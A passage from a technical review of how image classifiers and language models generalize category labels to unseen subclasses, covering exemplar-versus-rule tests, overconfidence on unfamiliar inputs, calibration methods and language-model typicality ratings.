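| Partial exposure | Green diamond | Purple diamond, purple circle | "Dax" | Either |

In the cue-conflict condition, color and shape predict the name equally well, so the answer shows only which feature the learner prefers. In the zero-shot condition, the learner has never seen a circle, and rule-based and exemplar-based learners both go by color. The partial-exposure condition adds a purple circle. A rule-based learner has now seen feps of both shapes and concludes that shape doesn't matter. An exemplar-based learner has no reason to prefer either name, because the green circle matches the green diamond in color and the purple circle in shape.

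Dasgupta and colleagues turned this into a score:

exemplar-versus-rule score = zero-shot accuracy − partial-exposure accuracy

A score of 0 indicates a rule-based learner, and higher scores indicate more reliance on overall similarity. Preference for a feature is a separate measure, equal to cue-conflict accuracy minus 0.5.

The same design also works for unseen subclasses. Suppose an exemplar model is trained on songbirds and dogs, then tested on penguins. Its attention is split equally between feathers and how aquatic an animal is, any two animals differ by 0 or 4 on each axis, and sensitivity is 1. The model classifies a penguin as a bird with probability 0.88. Adding as many seals as there are dogs, all labeled "mammal", lowers the probability to 0.47, although feathers still separate every bird in training from every mammal. If all the attention were on feathers, the probability would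 be 0.98 before the seals were added and 0.96 after.

Dasgupta and colleagues collected no data from people. For the cue-conflict condition, they cite a 1988 study of the shape bias, people's tendency to extend new names by shape, and expect people to call the green circle a "fep". They also state that after partial exposure people typically call it a "dax", as a rule-based learner would. Other research suggests that whether people apply a rule depends on how they learned the categories. Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021), in *How do we generalize?*, describe a 2012 experiment in which people applied a rule to unfamiliar stimuli only if the rule was easy to put into words.

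### Points, film reviews and faces

The simplest version of the test used points on a plane, with the label depending on only one axis. Dasgupta and colleagues first checked the score on models whose behavior they already knew. Linear logistic regression, which draws a straight boundary, scored 0. A Gaussian process, which predicts a label from nearby training points, scored high, and its score rose when they made it rely on closer points.

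Small neural networks scored between the two, and wider ones scored higher. The score seems to depend on how many features a model uses. When Dasgupta and colleagues gave the regression an extra feature, the product of the two coordinates, its score rose above 0. Adding a penalty that pushes a model to use few features brought the score back to 0.

For text, they trained a small network to label film reviews as positive or negative. The irrelevant feature was whether a review contained the word "film", which is about equally common in both kinds of review. They left one combination of sentiment and this feature out of the training reviews, then tested the network on that combination.

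For images, they used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labeled with attributes such as "male", "blond hair" and "mouth open". The table includes two of their tests on blond men. In the first, the networks learned to label faces as male or not, and partial exposure meant adding blond women to the training set. In the second, the networks learned to label hair as blond or not, and partial exposure meant adding men with other hair colors.

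| Test | Zero-shot accuracy | Partial-exposure accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 84% | 30% | 0.54 |
| Whether a blond man is male | 75% | 60% | 0.15 |
| Whether a blond man is blond | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |

The networks labeled blond men as male more accurately when their training photographs included no blond people than when the photographs included correctly labeled blond women but no blond men.

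The result for reviews is partly due to how easy the word "film" is to detect. In the cue-conflict condition, the network was only 20% accurate, so it mostly relied on the word rather than the sentiment. The faces are better evidence because Dasgupta and colleagues tested six pairs of attributes, some about equally easy to learn. Scores were higher when the irrelevant attribute was easier, but the trend across pairs implied a positive score even when both attributes were equally difficult. Network size made no consistent difference.

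Another explanation is that the networks follow correlations. If the training set includes blond women but no blond men, blond hair predicts that a person isn't male. Dasgupta and colleagues tried other mixtures of photographs with the same correlation (0.58), and the drop in accuracy almost disappeared. However, with equal numbers of each label, they could keep the correlation the same only by including some examples of the missing combination. Those networks had already seen the combination they had to label, so their better results are less surprising.

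A high score shows that irrelevant features affect the label. That could happen because the network stores examples and compares new items with them, but it would also happen in a decision-bound model whose boundary depends on both features.

### Rules in the weights, examples in the context

A *transformer*, the kind of network behind most language models, can use examples either by training on them, which changes its weights, or by receiving them in its input, or *context*, which leaves the weights unchanged. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, applied the partial-exposure test to both.

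Their small transformers learned from artificial items made of two blocks of 32 numbers, and only one block predicted the label. When the examples were in the training data, the transformers always followed the rule on the missing combination. When the examples were in the context, they chose about equally between the two labels that an exemplar-based learner would consider. They rarely chose the third available label, so they weren't guessing.

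Chan and colleagues then tested a language model with 70 billion weights by giving it descriptions of features, such as color and shape, paired with nonsense names. The model already tended to choose names by color, so they measured how much more often it used a feature when that feature predicted the name. It used both color and shape more often when they were predictive, so it was partly rule-based even when generalizing from context. A model with 7 billion weights was less rule-based, and one with 1 billion behaved almost exactly like an exemplar model.

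Size alone probably doesn't explain this, because making the small transformers larger had no such effect. They did generalize by rule from context after training on sequences that could only be solved with a rule. Chan and colleagues suggest that ordinary language contains many rule-like patterns, which large models learn.

The results for weights conflict with those of Dasgupta and colleagues, whose networks also learned through their weights but relied on irrelevant features. One likely reason is that the transformers received the two features as separate, equally clear blocks of numbers, whereas a face classifier has to extract "male" and "blond" from pixels. This can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary networks were partly exemplar-based even on points in a plane.

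Later tests are also divided:

- *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) reports that transformers do addition by relying on similar sums in their training data, and so fail on longer numbers. Their use of examples in the context looked similar. This counts against a general preference for rules in the weights.
- *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) used a task in which the answer depends on whether the number of 1s in a pattern is odd or even. Changing any one digit reverses the answer, so the patterns most similar to a missing one all suggest the wrong answer. Small transformers could still learn the right answer for patterns that were missing from their direct training signal, which similarity alone cannot explain.
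- *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) reports that transformers trained on several families of mathematical functions failed to combine them from examples in the context. Training on one particular combination let them handle other combinations too. This fits Chan and colleagues' finding that training data can change how a transformer uses its context.

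Transformers can evidently learn rules that conflict with similarity, at least on small artificial tasks. This doesn't show whether an image classifier does so for a label like "bird".

### Where do errors on unseen subclasses go?

The similarity hypothesis predicts that most of a network's errors on unseen big cats would be the rival label "cat", so these animals look like a good test. Su and colleagues took their 25 categories from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They report the network's error rate for each category but not which wrong labels it gave, so this prediction remains untested.

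The 5% accuracy is still strong evidence against the whole-category hypothesis for this label, because a network that had learned what big cats have in common would have labeled far more of the unseen ones correctly. But the network didn't necessarily go by overall similarity. It could have learned a poor rule, such as one based on a particular coat pattern.

Even a complete list of the errors might not show which explanation is right, since a network with a poor rule could also call most big cats "cat". Researchers could instead train a second network on data without cats. If the first network mislabeled unseen big cats because they resembled the cats in its training data, the second should be more accurate on them, much as accuracy on blond men rose when blond women were left out of training. If the errors were spread over many labels, accuracy should hardly change.

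High accuracy on unseen dogs and birds fits both hypotheses, and so does the improvement from training on four subclasses per category instead of one. Training on more subclasses makes it more likely that an unseen one has a close relative in the training set, but it also eliminates more incorrect rules for the category. The iNaturalist photographs would allow a better test, because biological classification provides a measure of relatedness that doesn't depend on any network. If similarity matters, accuracy should be highest for unseen species that share a genus with a seen one, lower for those that share only a family, and lowest for those that share only an order.

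*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) examined the most confident errors on pictures from new categories, for which the network had no correct label. The network tended to choose the familiar category closest in meaning. This supports the similarity hypothesis, but the comparison covered only a handful of pictures.

The same paper shows that some confident errors on unseen subclasses have a simpler cause, which is that the picture also contains an object from a seen subclass. In one picture, a bird is in front of a computer monitor, and monitors were a seen subclass of "equipment". In another, a vehicle is behind a fence, and fences were a seen subclass of "man-made structure". In such cases the wrong label is accurate for something in the picture, so we can't conclude that the network confused a bird with a monitor.

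Networks that learn fine-grained labels also tend to treat an unfamiliar kind as a familiar one. *Arbor* describes how such a classifier, trained without any broad labels, assigns an unseen class to another class in the same broad category. For example, it might label a kiwi as an emu, another bird.

In *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks helps in Subpopulation Shift*, Mukherjee, Garg and Roy (2021) measured how serious an error is by counting the steps between the true and predicted categories in a tree. In their example, mistaking a cat for a dog is an error of two steps, and mistaking it for a salamander is an error of four. They trained networks to choose a broad group, such as mammals, before a narrower category. The later layers learned from a picture only if the network had already chosen the right group.

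Giving a network information about how categories are organized improved its accuracy on unseen subclasses by up to 3% and reduced the distance between its wrong labels and the correct ones by up to 11%. These gains are small, so the network apparently still didn't learn what defines the categories.

Networks do much better when engineers specify the defining features. *What You See Is What You Certify* (2026) tested networks that first identify the parts of an artificial bird and then match them to a written list of parts for each class. Most designs were 78% to 81% accurate when choosing among ten classes they had never seen, compared with 10% for guessing. These networks can recognize familiar parts in new combinations, as the whole-category hypothesis requires, but they don't have to work out which parts matter. Even so, when one design could choose among all 50 classes, 99.8% of the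 wrong answers it marked as reliable named a class it had seen before.

### A study in which distance made no difference

The similarity hypothesis seems to imply that networks should be less accurate on classes further from any in their training data. Le Cacheux, Popescu and Le Borgne (2020), in *Webly Supervised Semantic Embeddings for Large Scale Zero-Shot Learning*, found no such relationship across 500 unseen classes, where the correlation between accuracy and distance to the nearest class seen in training was −0.02.

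The system had to name the unseen class each picture belonged to, not just a broad category. It learned from 1,000 seen ImageNet classes how picture features relate to embeddings of class names. The embeddings came from text, mostly the titles and tags of Flickr photographs. The system then chose whichever of the 500 unseen class names best fitted the picture's features. It was right 17% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing.

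This result is weak evidence against the similarity hypothesis as stated here, for two reasons. First, a close relative in the training data could not supply the right answer, because no seen class shared its label with an unseen one. A network trained on the label "fungus" could label a morel correctly because it looks like an agaric, another fungus, but Le Cacheux and colleagues' system had to answer "morel". Second, the system could not mistake an unseen class for a similar seen one, because it was not allowed to choose seen classes.

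Accuracy depended slightly more on competition between the unseen classes. It correlated at −0.22 with the number of unseen classes that were closer to the correct class than the nearest seen class was. The system labeled morels, which have no unseen siblings, correctly 63% of the time, but its accuracy was 3% or less on holly, teak and grevillea, which have many unseen relatives. When it was wrong, it tended to choose classes near the correct one, as the similarity hypothesis predicts.

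The measure of distance may also have hidden a relationship. Le Cacheux and colleagues measured distance by counting steps in WordNet, a large dictionary-like hierarchy. *BREEDS* (2020), the source of the Living-17 and Nonliving-26 datasets, points out that steps in WordNet don't reliably reflect how specific a category is. For instance, WordNet's branch for "dog" is 25 times the size of its branch for "cat".

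NAVER LABS Europe's *Concept generalization in visual representation learning* uses a different measure of distance in meaning to sort 5,000 unseen classes into five levels, which it describes as increasingly challenging. Its test doesn't directly answer the question either, because it trains a new last layer on labeled pictures of those classes.

### Is a narrow label a mistake?

All these tests count a network as wrong if it doesn't apply "bird" to an unseen bird. But the training data don't determine how far a label should extend. If a network is trained on pictures of songbirds and penguins, "songbird or penguin" fits the label as well as "bird" does. On this view, a network that learns the narrower meaning has made a reasonable inference, and people call it an error only because they know what the label was supposed to mean.

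Xu and Tenenbaum's account of word learning strengthens the objection. If "bird" covers twice as many things as "songbird or penguin", 20 random examples that are all songbirds or penguins favor the narrower meaning by about a million to one. The kiwis may be missing for another reason, such as where the photographers live, but a learner can't tell this from the pictures alone.

People can still extend such categories from examples. In an experiment in *BREEDS*, people saw two groups of pictures without being told what the groups were, then sorted pictures of unseen subclasses into the two groups. They were only slightly less accurate than on new pictures of the seen subclasses, and on Living-17 the difference was within the margin of error. In the same kind of two-way choice, the best network was more accurate than people on seen subclasses and less accurate on unseen ones.

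This shows that the examples are enough for someone with ordinary knowledge to pass the tests. It doesn't refute the objection, because these people, like Xu and Tenenbaum's students, already knew the categories.

Some evidence also suggests that the networks detect the relevant features but have not learned how to label them. In *BREEDS*, retraining only the last layer on labeled pictures of the unseen subclasses raised accuracy on them considerably, though not to the level of networks trained on those subclasses from the start.

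Dyballa and colleagues found something similar with vision transformers and other networks that they tuned on 15 categories and tested on five kinds of flower. When they grouped one transformer's embeddings without labels, the groups matched the true kinds of flower poorly, scoring 0.26 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.84 for the familiar categories. But a linear layer trained on labeled flowers was 90% accurate. Both experiments supplied labels for the unfamiliar kinds, and the objection is that this information is missing.

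The objection is weaker when applied to the labels the networks give instead. A cautious learner might refuse to call a kiwi a bird, but nothing in its examples would justify calling the kiwi a mammal. A network that does so applies "bird" narrowly but extends "mammal" to an animal with feathers. This happens partly because the classifier's design forces the network to choose one of its labels.

That requirement doesn't justify high confidence. If two rules fit the training data equally well, but one labels the kiwi "bird" and the other "mammal", a learner with no reason to prefer either rule should give each label a probability of about 0.5. Su and colleagues' network labeled 5% of unseen big cats correctly, with a mean confidence of roughly 86%.

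The network's overconfidence could come from the same incomplete data as its labels, since training rewarded high confidence on the seen subclasses and never penalized it on the others. Being 86% sure what to call kiwis is still unreasonable, because the lack of evidence about them is a good reason to be unsure.

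## Why does confidence stay high on unfamiliar members, and what lowers it?

A network's confidence on a kind of animal it never saw in training is a side effect of what it learned from other animals. Researchers have proposed several reasons why this confidence tends to be high, but some apply only to pictures much stranger than one of a kiwi.

### Softmax and growing logits

Softmax, like the ratio rule, compares the known labels only with one another, so a large gap between the logits gives high confidence even if the evidence for every label is weak.

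Softmax alone doesn't explain why the gaps between logits are so large. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that in ReLU networks, a common type, the gaps grow without limit as inputs move away from the training data. ReLU units pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. A network built from them divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and acts as a single linear layer within each.

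Suppose we multiply every number in an input *x* by a growing factor α. The input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where the logit for label *k* is

logit of *k* = α(*v*ₖ · *x*) + *a*ₖ

The weights *v*ₖ and the constant *a*ₖ are fixed within the region. As α grows, the label with the largest *v*ₖ · *x* increases its lead over the others in proportion to α, so its probability approaches 1. The proof covers almost every starting input, as long as no two labels have identical weights in the region. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, because after all the logits are halved, the input still reaches the same confidence further out.

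An exemplar model behaves differently. The table uses the earlier scale of how aquatic an animal is, with songbirds at 1, 2 and 3 and fish at 11, 12 and 13. The linear layer has logits of 0.1*x* − 0.1 for "bird" and 0.6*x* − 3.6 for "fish", and the exemplar model has a sensitivity of 0.3. (Both respond more gently than in the earlier examples, to make the changes easier to see.)

| Position of the item | Confidence in "fish", linear layer | Exemplar model, ratio rule | Exemplar model, softmax on the sums |
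|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 78% | 82% | 76% |
| 12 | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 95% | 57% |
| 40 | over 99.9999% | 95% | 50% |

Beyond the last fish, each step reduces the item's similarity to every stored animal by the same factor. The ratio rule's answer therefore stops changing, while the confidence from softmax on the sums still falls to chance. Hein and colleagues proved a similar result for networks whose logits are sums of similarities based on squared distance. Far from the training data, the networks' confidence approaches 1 divided by the number of labels.

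The theorem about ReLU networks doesn't directly apply to photographs, because pixel brightness has a maximum. To test whether confidence stays high despite this limit, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a network trained on CIFAR-10 was 99.9% confident about it, then forced the pixels back into the valid range. The network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the resulting images.

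Distance from all the training data probably isn't the main reason for high confidence on unseen subclasses. A clear photograph of a kiwi doesn't resemble amplified noise, and Su and colleagues found that embeddings of unseen subclasses were, if anything, slightly closer to the familiar class centers than embeddings of seen subclasses were.

### Features that coarse labels leave out

A network trained to identify bird species benefits from detecting bill length, which separates a curlew from many other shorebirds, but a network trained only to recognize birds can ignore it. If the embedding contains no information about bill length, no later step can use the kiwi's unusually long bill to lower confidence.

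Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, provide some evidence for this explanation. They trained networks on 210,323 photographs of 745 bird species, labelled by species, genus, family or order. They tested whether a network's highest logit could distinguish familiar birds from new ones. When a network was trained on orders, its highest logit was larger for a familiar bird than for a bird from a new order 73% of the time. Training on finer labels improved this result, and species labels worked best.

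Fine labels made little difference to calibration in Su and colleagues' test, which had far fewer subclasses, so such labels may help only when they cover many kinds. The two studies also measured different things. Lang and colleagues measured how well the network detected new birds, which had no correct label, rather than whether its confidence was justified.

New species were hardest to detect when they belonged to a familiar genus. A network trained on species scored the familiar bird higher than a new species of this kind only 68% of the time. Lang and colleagues call this the "familiarity trap", because the network confidently mistakes the new species for a close relative. For a network with coarse labels, the trap matters only when the most similar familiar animal has a different label, as when an unseen big cat most resembles a domestic cat and the two are labeled differently.

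Lang and colleagues also tried penalizing embeddings that revealed a bird's genus, family or order, but this raised the 68% only to 70%. The penalty could also do more harm than good in a network with coarse labels, which needs the features that related species share.

### Missing features and new ones

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that networks respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A network can only use the features it has learned to detect. A new kind of object usually triggers fewer of them, so the network's highest logit is lower.

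In a made-up example, each of five features (feathers, wings, a beak, two legs and a perching posture) adds 1 to the logit for "bird", and the logits for the other two categories are 0. A songbird with all five features gets a confidence of 0.99. An unseen bird with four of them gets 0.96, even if it also has a crest unlike anything in training, because the network has no detector for such a crest. A toaster with none of the features gets 0.33. A kiwi's hair-like feathers might trigger the features for fur. It could then score 4 for "mammal" and 1 for "bird", and the network would label it a mammal with a confidence of 0.94.

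The hypothesis therefore predicts high confidence for any novel member that has most of a category's familiar features, whether or not that category is correct.

Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 categories and counted how many features responded strongly to each picture. The average was about 10 for pictures from the six training categories and 6 for pictures from the other four. In a second experiment, they blurred the objects in photographs to find out which features responded to the object and not just the background. They then tested the network on 857 photographs from seven new categories. Differences in the measured novelty of these photographs came almost entirely from features that normally respond to a familiar object and raise its logit. For the photograph with the lowest top logit, weak responses from these features lowered the logit by 6.2, and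 all other features together lowered it by about 1.3.

The hypothesis also predicts that a hidden object will seem new, because hiding it removes familiar features. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the familiar objects, the network's ability to tell them from new ones fell from 67% to 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

All these tests used new categories, for which the network had no correct label. The results still resemble those of Su and colleagues, who found that distance from the nearest class center did not help detect unseen subclasses. In Dietterich and Guyer's tests on five datasets, the same distance score did much worse than the highest logit. On one dataset, the distance score ranked a new object as more unusual than a familiar one only 45% of the time, compared with 81% for the highest logit.

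### Why blur lowers confidence more than a new subclass

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict the idea that networks are confident about unfamiliar inputs. Across eight datasets, predictions tended to drift toward a constant answer as inputs became less like the training data. That constant was close to the best answer a network could give without using the input. For a classifier, this means giving each label a probability equal to its share of the training data, or 4% each for 25 equally common labels.

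They attribute the drift to how signals pass through the layers. Each layer multiplies its input by learned weights and adds learned constants. The weights match patterns that are common in training, so an input without those patterns produces a weaker signal, which often shrinks further from layer to layer. The constants stay the same, so they increasingly determine the answer. Suppose a clear photograph of a fish has a logit of 5 for "fish" and 0 for each of the other two labels, giving a confidence of 0.99. If the signal shrinks to half its strength, confidence falls to 0.86. At a quarter of its strength, confidence is 0.64, and with no signal it is 0.33.

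*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) suggests that such an answer comes from early training, when networks match the overall label frequencies and ignore the input. The learned constants contribute to this.

The drift is not limited to damaged pictures. Kang and colleagues also observed it on Living-17 and Nonliving-26, where the test pictures show unseen subclasses. But a drift toward caution can be much too small to keep up with the loss of accuracy. Su and colleagues' results for ResNet-18, the network Kang and colleagues used on these datasets, show how small it is:

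| Dataset | Accuracy, seen to unseen | Confidence, seen to unseen | Confidence of the constant answer | Share of the way to the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 90% to 61% | 94% to 86% | 6% | 9% |
| Nonliving-26 | 84% to 47% | 90% to 75% | 4% | 18% |

Blur and noise weaken the edges and textures that many features depend on, so they can shrink the combined signal from those features. A clear photograph of an unseen big cat still has sharp fur, eyes and ears, which can trigger familiar features at full strength. This would explain why damaged pictures lowered confidence much more than unseen subclasses did, even when accuracy fell by the same amount.

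Two exceptions to the drift support this explanation. When Kang and colleagues added speckled noise to photographs of faces, the output of an age-estimating network moved further from the constant answer, and the signal inside the network grew stronger. Its age estimates rose, perhaps because the noise looked like wrinkles. Handwritten digits altered to fool a network had a similar effect. Both kinds of picture were unlike the training data but strongly activated the network's features. The same is true of Hein and colleagues' amplified inputs, because multiplying an input by a large number strengthens its signal.

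The explanation is still partly a guess for unseen subclasses, because Kang and colleagues measured the shrinking signals on rotated digits, noisy photographs, sketches and other artistic renditions, but not on the unseen subclasses in their own datasets.

### Training for low confidence on noise

If a network is highly confident because nothing in training discourages it, engineers can add examples that do. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and penalized the network for being confident about them. In a stronger version, they first altered each noise image slightly to make the network as confident as possible, then trained it on the altered images. The table gives the mean confidence of networks trained to recognize the ten CIFAR-10 categories.

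| Test pictures | Ordinary training | With noise | With altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar categories) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 (other categories) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The training removed unwarranted confidence on noise and much of it on house numbers, but had no effect on confidence for photographs of other objects and animals (CIFAR-100). Hein and colleagues didn't test unseen subclasses, which are usually even more like the training pictures. The CIFAR-100 result suggests that the method would do little to lower confidence on them.

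Other methods change the output layer. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose score exceeds those of the original classes when the input is far from the training data, and proves that confidence in the original labels cannot approach 1 there. The guarantee doesn't cover an unseen subclass that lies close to the wrong category.

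*Fitted Learning* (Kardan and Stanley, 2016) gave each label several competing outputs and multiplied them to get the final score. With two outputs per label, each learns to give 0.5 on its own category, so the score is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. The outputs tend to agree only near the training examples. If an unfamiliar input makes them give 0.9 and 0.1, the score drops to 0.36. Kardan and Stanley tested the method on handwritten digits and on artificial images designed to fool networks, but not on new kinds within a known category.

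### Training on people's disagreements

An ordinary label gives one answer a probability of 1, even if the picture is ambiguous. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, replaced these labels with the spread of people's answers in CIFAR-10H, so that the network learns to be less confident where people disagree. They trained eight network designs on 9,000 pictures at a time, once with ordinary labels and once with people's answers.

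The ImageNet-Far test comes close to using unseen subclasses. It includes zebras labelled "horse", and ibexes and gazelles labelled "deer". Some people would reject these labels, so some errors on this test may not be the network's fault.

| Test | Accuracy, ordinary labels | Accuracy, people's answers | Cross-entropy, ordinary labels | Cross-entropy, people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
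| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Cross-entropy is the average of −log(probability given to the correct label), so lower is better. A network that always gave each of the ten labels a probability of 0.1 would score 2.3. On ImageNet-Far, the networks trained on ordinary labels scored above 2.3, even though they were right about half the time, because they gave the correct label very little probability when they were wrong. The networks trained on people's answers scored below 2.3. Their accuracy was only 2 points higher, so most of the improvement must have come from more sensible probabilities.

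Peterson and colleagues also found that these networks were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right, but they measured this on familiar kinds of pictures. They didn't report calibration error on ImageNet-Far, so we don't know how much overconfidence remained there. The method is also expensive because it needs many human judgments for each picture.

### Prototypes that can report a new kind

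A more informative label for a photograph of a forklift would be "a vehicle, but of a kind not seen in training". *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes* (Hase, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that can give such labels. Each of its prototypes is the embedding of a small patch of a training picture, such as a patch showing a wheel. The network compares patches of a new picture with prototypes for broad categories, then with prototypes for the kinds within a category. A separate detector for each broad category tests whether the picture shows one of the familiar kinds.

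A network organized around prototypes was trained on 15 kinds of object and tested on 15 others from the same broad categories. The familiar vehicles were ambulances, pickups and sports cars, and the new ones included forklifts and tractors. On the new kinds, the network chose the right broad label 62.2% of the time, compared with 62.3% for an ordinary network and about 17% for guessing. On familiar kinds, both networks were about 93% accurate. Organizing the network around prototypes therefore didn't help it apply broad labels to new kinds of object.

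The detectors distinguished familiar from new kinds 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But Hase and colleagues had trained each detector on examples of other new kinds. For instance, they trained the vehicle detector on three of the new kinds of vehicle and tested it on the fourth. A developer would need some examples of unfamiliar kinds to do the same.

Prototypes also don't prevent confident errors. A prototype's similarity score falls toward zero with distance, so it doesn't grow without limit as linear logits can. But in one of Hase and colleagues' examples, the network labeled a revolver, a kind of weapon it hadn't seen in training, an "everyday object" with 0.99 confidence. Parts of the picture had matched familiar prototypes of the wrong category, which is the kind of error the familiarity hypothesis predicts.

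*Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that gives each category several centers and labels a picture by the nearest one. This improved accuracy on ImageNet by about 0.3 points, but the reported gains are for familiar categories, not unseen subclasses. As with the ratio rule, the network can be confident about a picture that is far from every center.

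### Declining to answer

Kang and colleagues used the drift toward a constant answer to make a network more cautious. Their network predicts the reward for each possible choice, which is 1 for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common labels, always choosing the same label gives an average reward of (1 − 9 × 4) / 10 = −3.5. A network that has drifted all the way to the constant answer predicts −3.5 for every label and 0 for declining, so it declines.

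They tested this method on unseen subclasses, using Living-17 and Nonliving-26. The network declined more often on these than on familiar subclasses and earned more reward than an ordinary classifier. However, the comparison favors the new method because the ordinary classifier never declined. With these rewards, answering is better than declining only when the probability of being right is above 0.8. A fairer comparison would use an ordinary classifier that declines whenever its confidence is below 0.8, although overconfidence would make it answer too often on unseen subclasses.

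### Broader training and recent recalibration methods

If networks detect new categories only by the absence of familiar features, learning more features should make new categories easier to detect. Dietterich and Guyer tested this on CIFAR-100 by adding 80 extra categories to a network's training, alongside the 10 it had to recognize. The highest logit was then higher for a familiar picture than for one from a new category 89% of the time, up from 76%.

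In Su and colleagues' tests on unseen subclasses, pretraining on ImageNet also improved calibration and detection much more than accuracy. Broader training seems to give a network more ways to detect unfamiliar inputs, without necessarily helping it choose the right coarse label.

Su and colleagues also cite, but did not test, several methods from 2025 and 2026 that recalibrate a network by giving more weight to calibration pictures that resemble the new test pictures. Unseen subclasses are a problem for these methods because none of the calibration pictures show them. If the calibration pictures most like a kiwi are small furry mammals that the network labels correctly, giving them more weight would make its confidence that the kiwi is a mammal seem justified.

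## Do language models handle atypical members differently?

Category members that people find atypical are seldom novel to a language model. The model learns by predicting words in an enormous amount of text, which includes statements that penguins are birds, and even the kiwi appears in encyclopedias and field guides. A language model can usually draw on such statements, while an image classifier that never trained on penguins has to label them from what it learned about other birds.

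A model could still treat atypical members differently from typical ones, and papers test this with three tasks that are easy to confuse:

- rating typicality, or how good an example of a bird a penguin is;
- deciding membership, or whether a penguin is a bird at all;
- extending a property, such as deciding whether penguins have a hormone that birds are said to have.

People's judgments of typicality and category membership can differ. For example, they rate 447 a poor example of an odd number without doubting that it is odd. A language model that gives penguins a low typicality rating therefore agrees with people, but it would be wrong to deny that penguins are birds.

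### Rating typicality

Early tests inferred typicality from a model's word predictions. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) tested models from 2018 to 2020, including BERT and GPT-2, by giving them the start of a sentence such as "A robin is a" and measuring the probability of "bird" as the next word. Over 565 items in ten categories, these probabilities had rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.41 with Rosch's 1975 typicality ratings. A much simpler program that uses only sequences of up to five words did about as well as some of the smaller networks, so part of the agreement may come from how often people write phrases like "a robin is a bird".

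This measure also depends on what else a writer might say. A sentence that begins "A penguin is a" could easily continue with "flightless", which leaves less probability for "bird" even if the model would always answer that penguins are birds.

Researchers can ask newer models for a rating directly. Heyman and Heyman (2023), in *The impact of ChatGPT on human data collection*, gave the February 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, the same rating scales that people had used. Its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with those of Dutch-speaking students and 0.63 with those of younger English-speaking adults. Both correlations were lowest for birds, at 0.27 and 0.40. ChatGPT agreed with the students' average rating less than any of the 28 students who had rated birds did, but more than any of the 28 who had rated musical instruments did.

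*Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model* (Gupta, Haarer and colleagues, 2025) compared typicality ratings in five languages from GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from 2024, with how readily native speakers had named each item. The average rank correlation over eight categories was 0.74 in French, 0.69 in English, 0.46 in German, 0.44 in Spanish and 0.17 in Portuguese. The Portuguese figure is hard to interpret because those names came from children aged 3 to 12. GPT-4 ratings have also been useful for less clearly defined categories. *Uncovering the semantics of concepts using GPT-4* (Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues, 2023) used them to measure how typical books are of literary genres, and they agreed with people's judgments at least as well as earlier methods that needed special training.

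Language models appear less similar to people when compared through their embeddings, which Vemuri and colleagues used, than through direct ratings. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 models, all released by early 2025, on 1,049 items from 34 categories in classic psychology experiments. They first grouped the items by the similarity of their embeddings. The groups matched human categories fairly well, with an average score of about 0.55 at each model's best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

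The order of items within each category matched human judgments much less well. Shani and colleagues measured how close the embedding of each item, such as "robin", was to that of its category name, "bird". The rank correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT, but below 0.15 for most models of the kind that power chatbots, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Shani and colleagues conclude that these models capture the boundaries of categories but miss much of the structure inside them.

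That conclusion holds for the embeddings Shani and colleagues examined, but not necessarily for the models' answers. The correlations come from the numbers a model assigns to a word before it processes any context. Correlations were even weaker in the layers that separated the categories best. A model could fail this test and still, when asked, rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. The method also requires access to a model's internal numbers, so the researchers could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

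Some disagreement may also arise because people see no one member of a category as clearly the most typical. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) compared how well models predicted Italian sentences of the form "X is a type of Y" for the kinds that people named most and least readily in each category. The models picked out the typical kind less accurately in categories for which people had named many kinds.

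### Deciding membership

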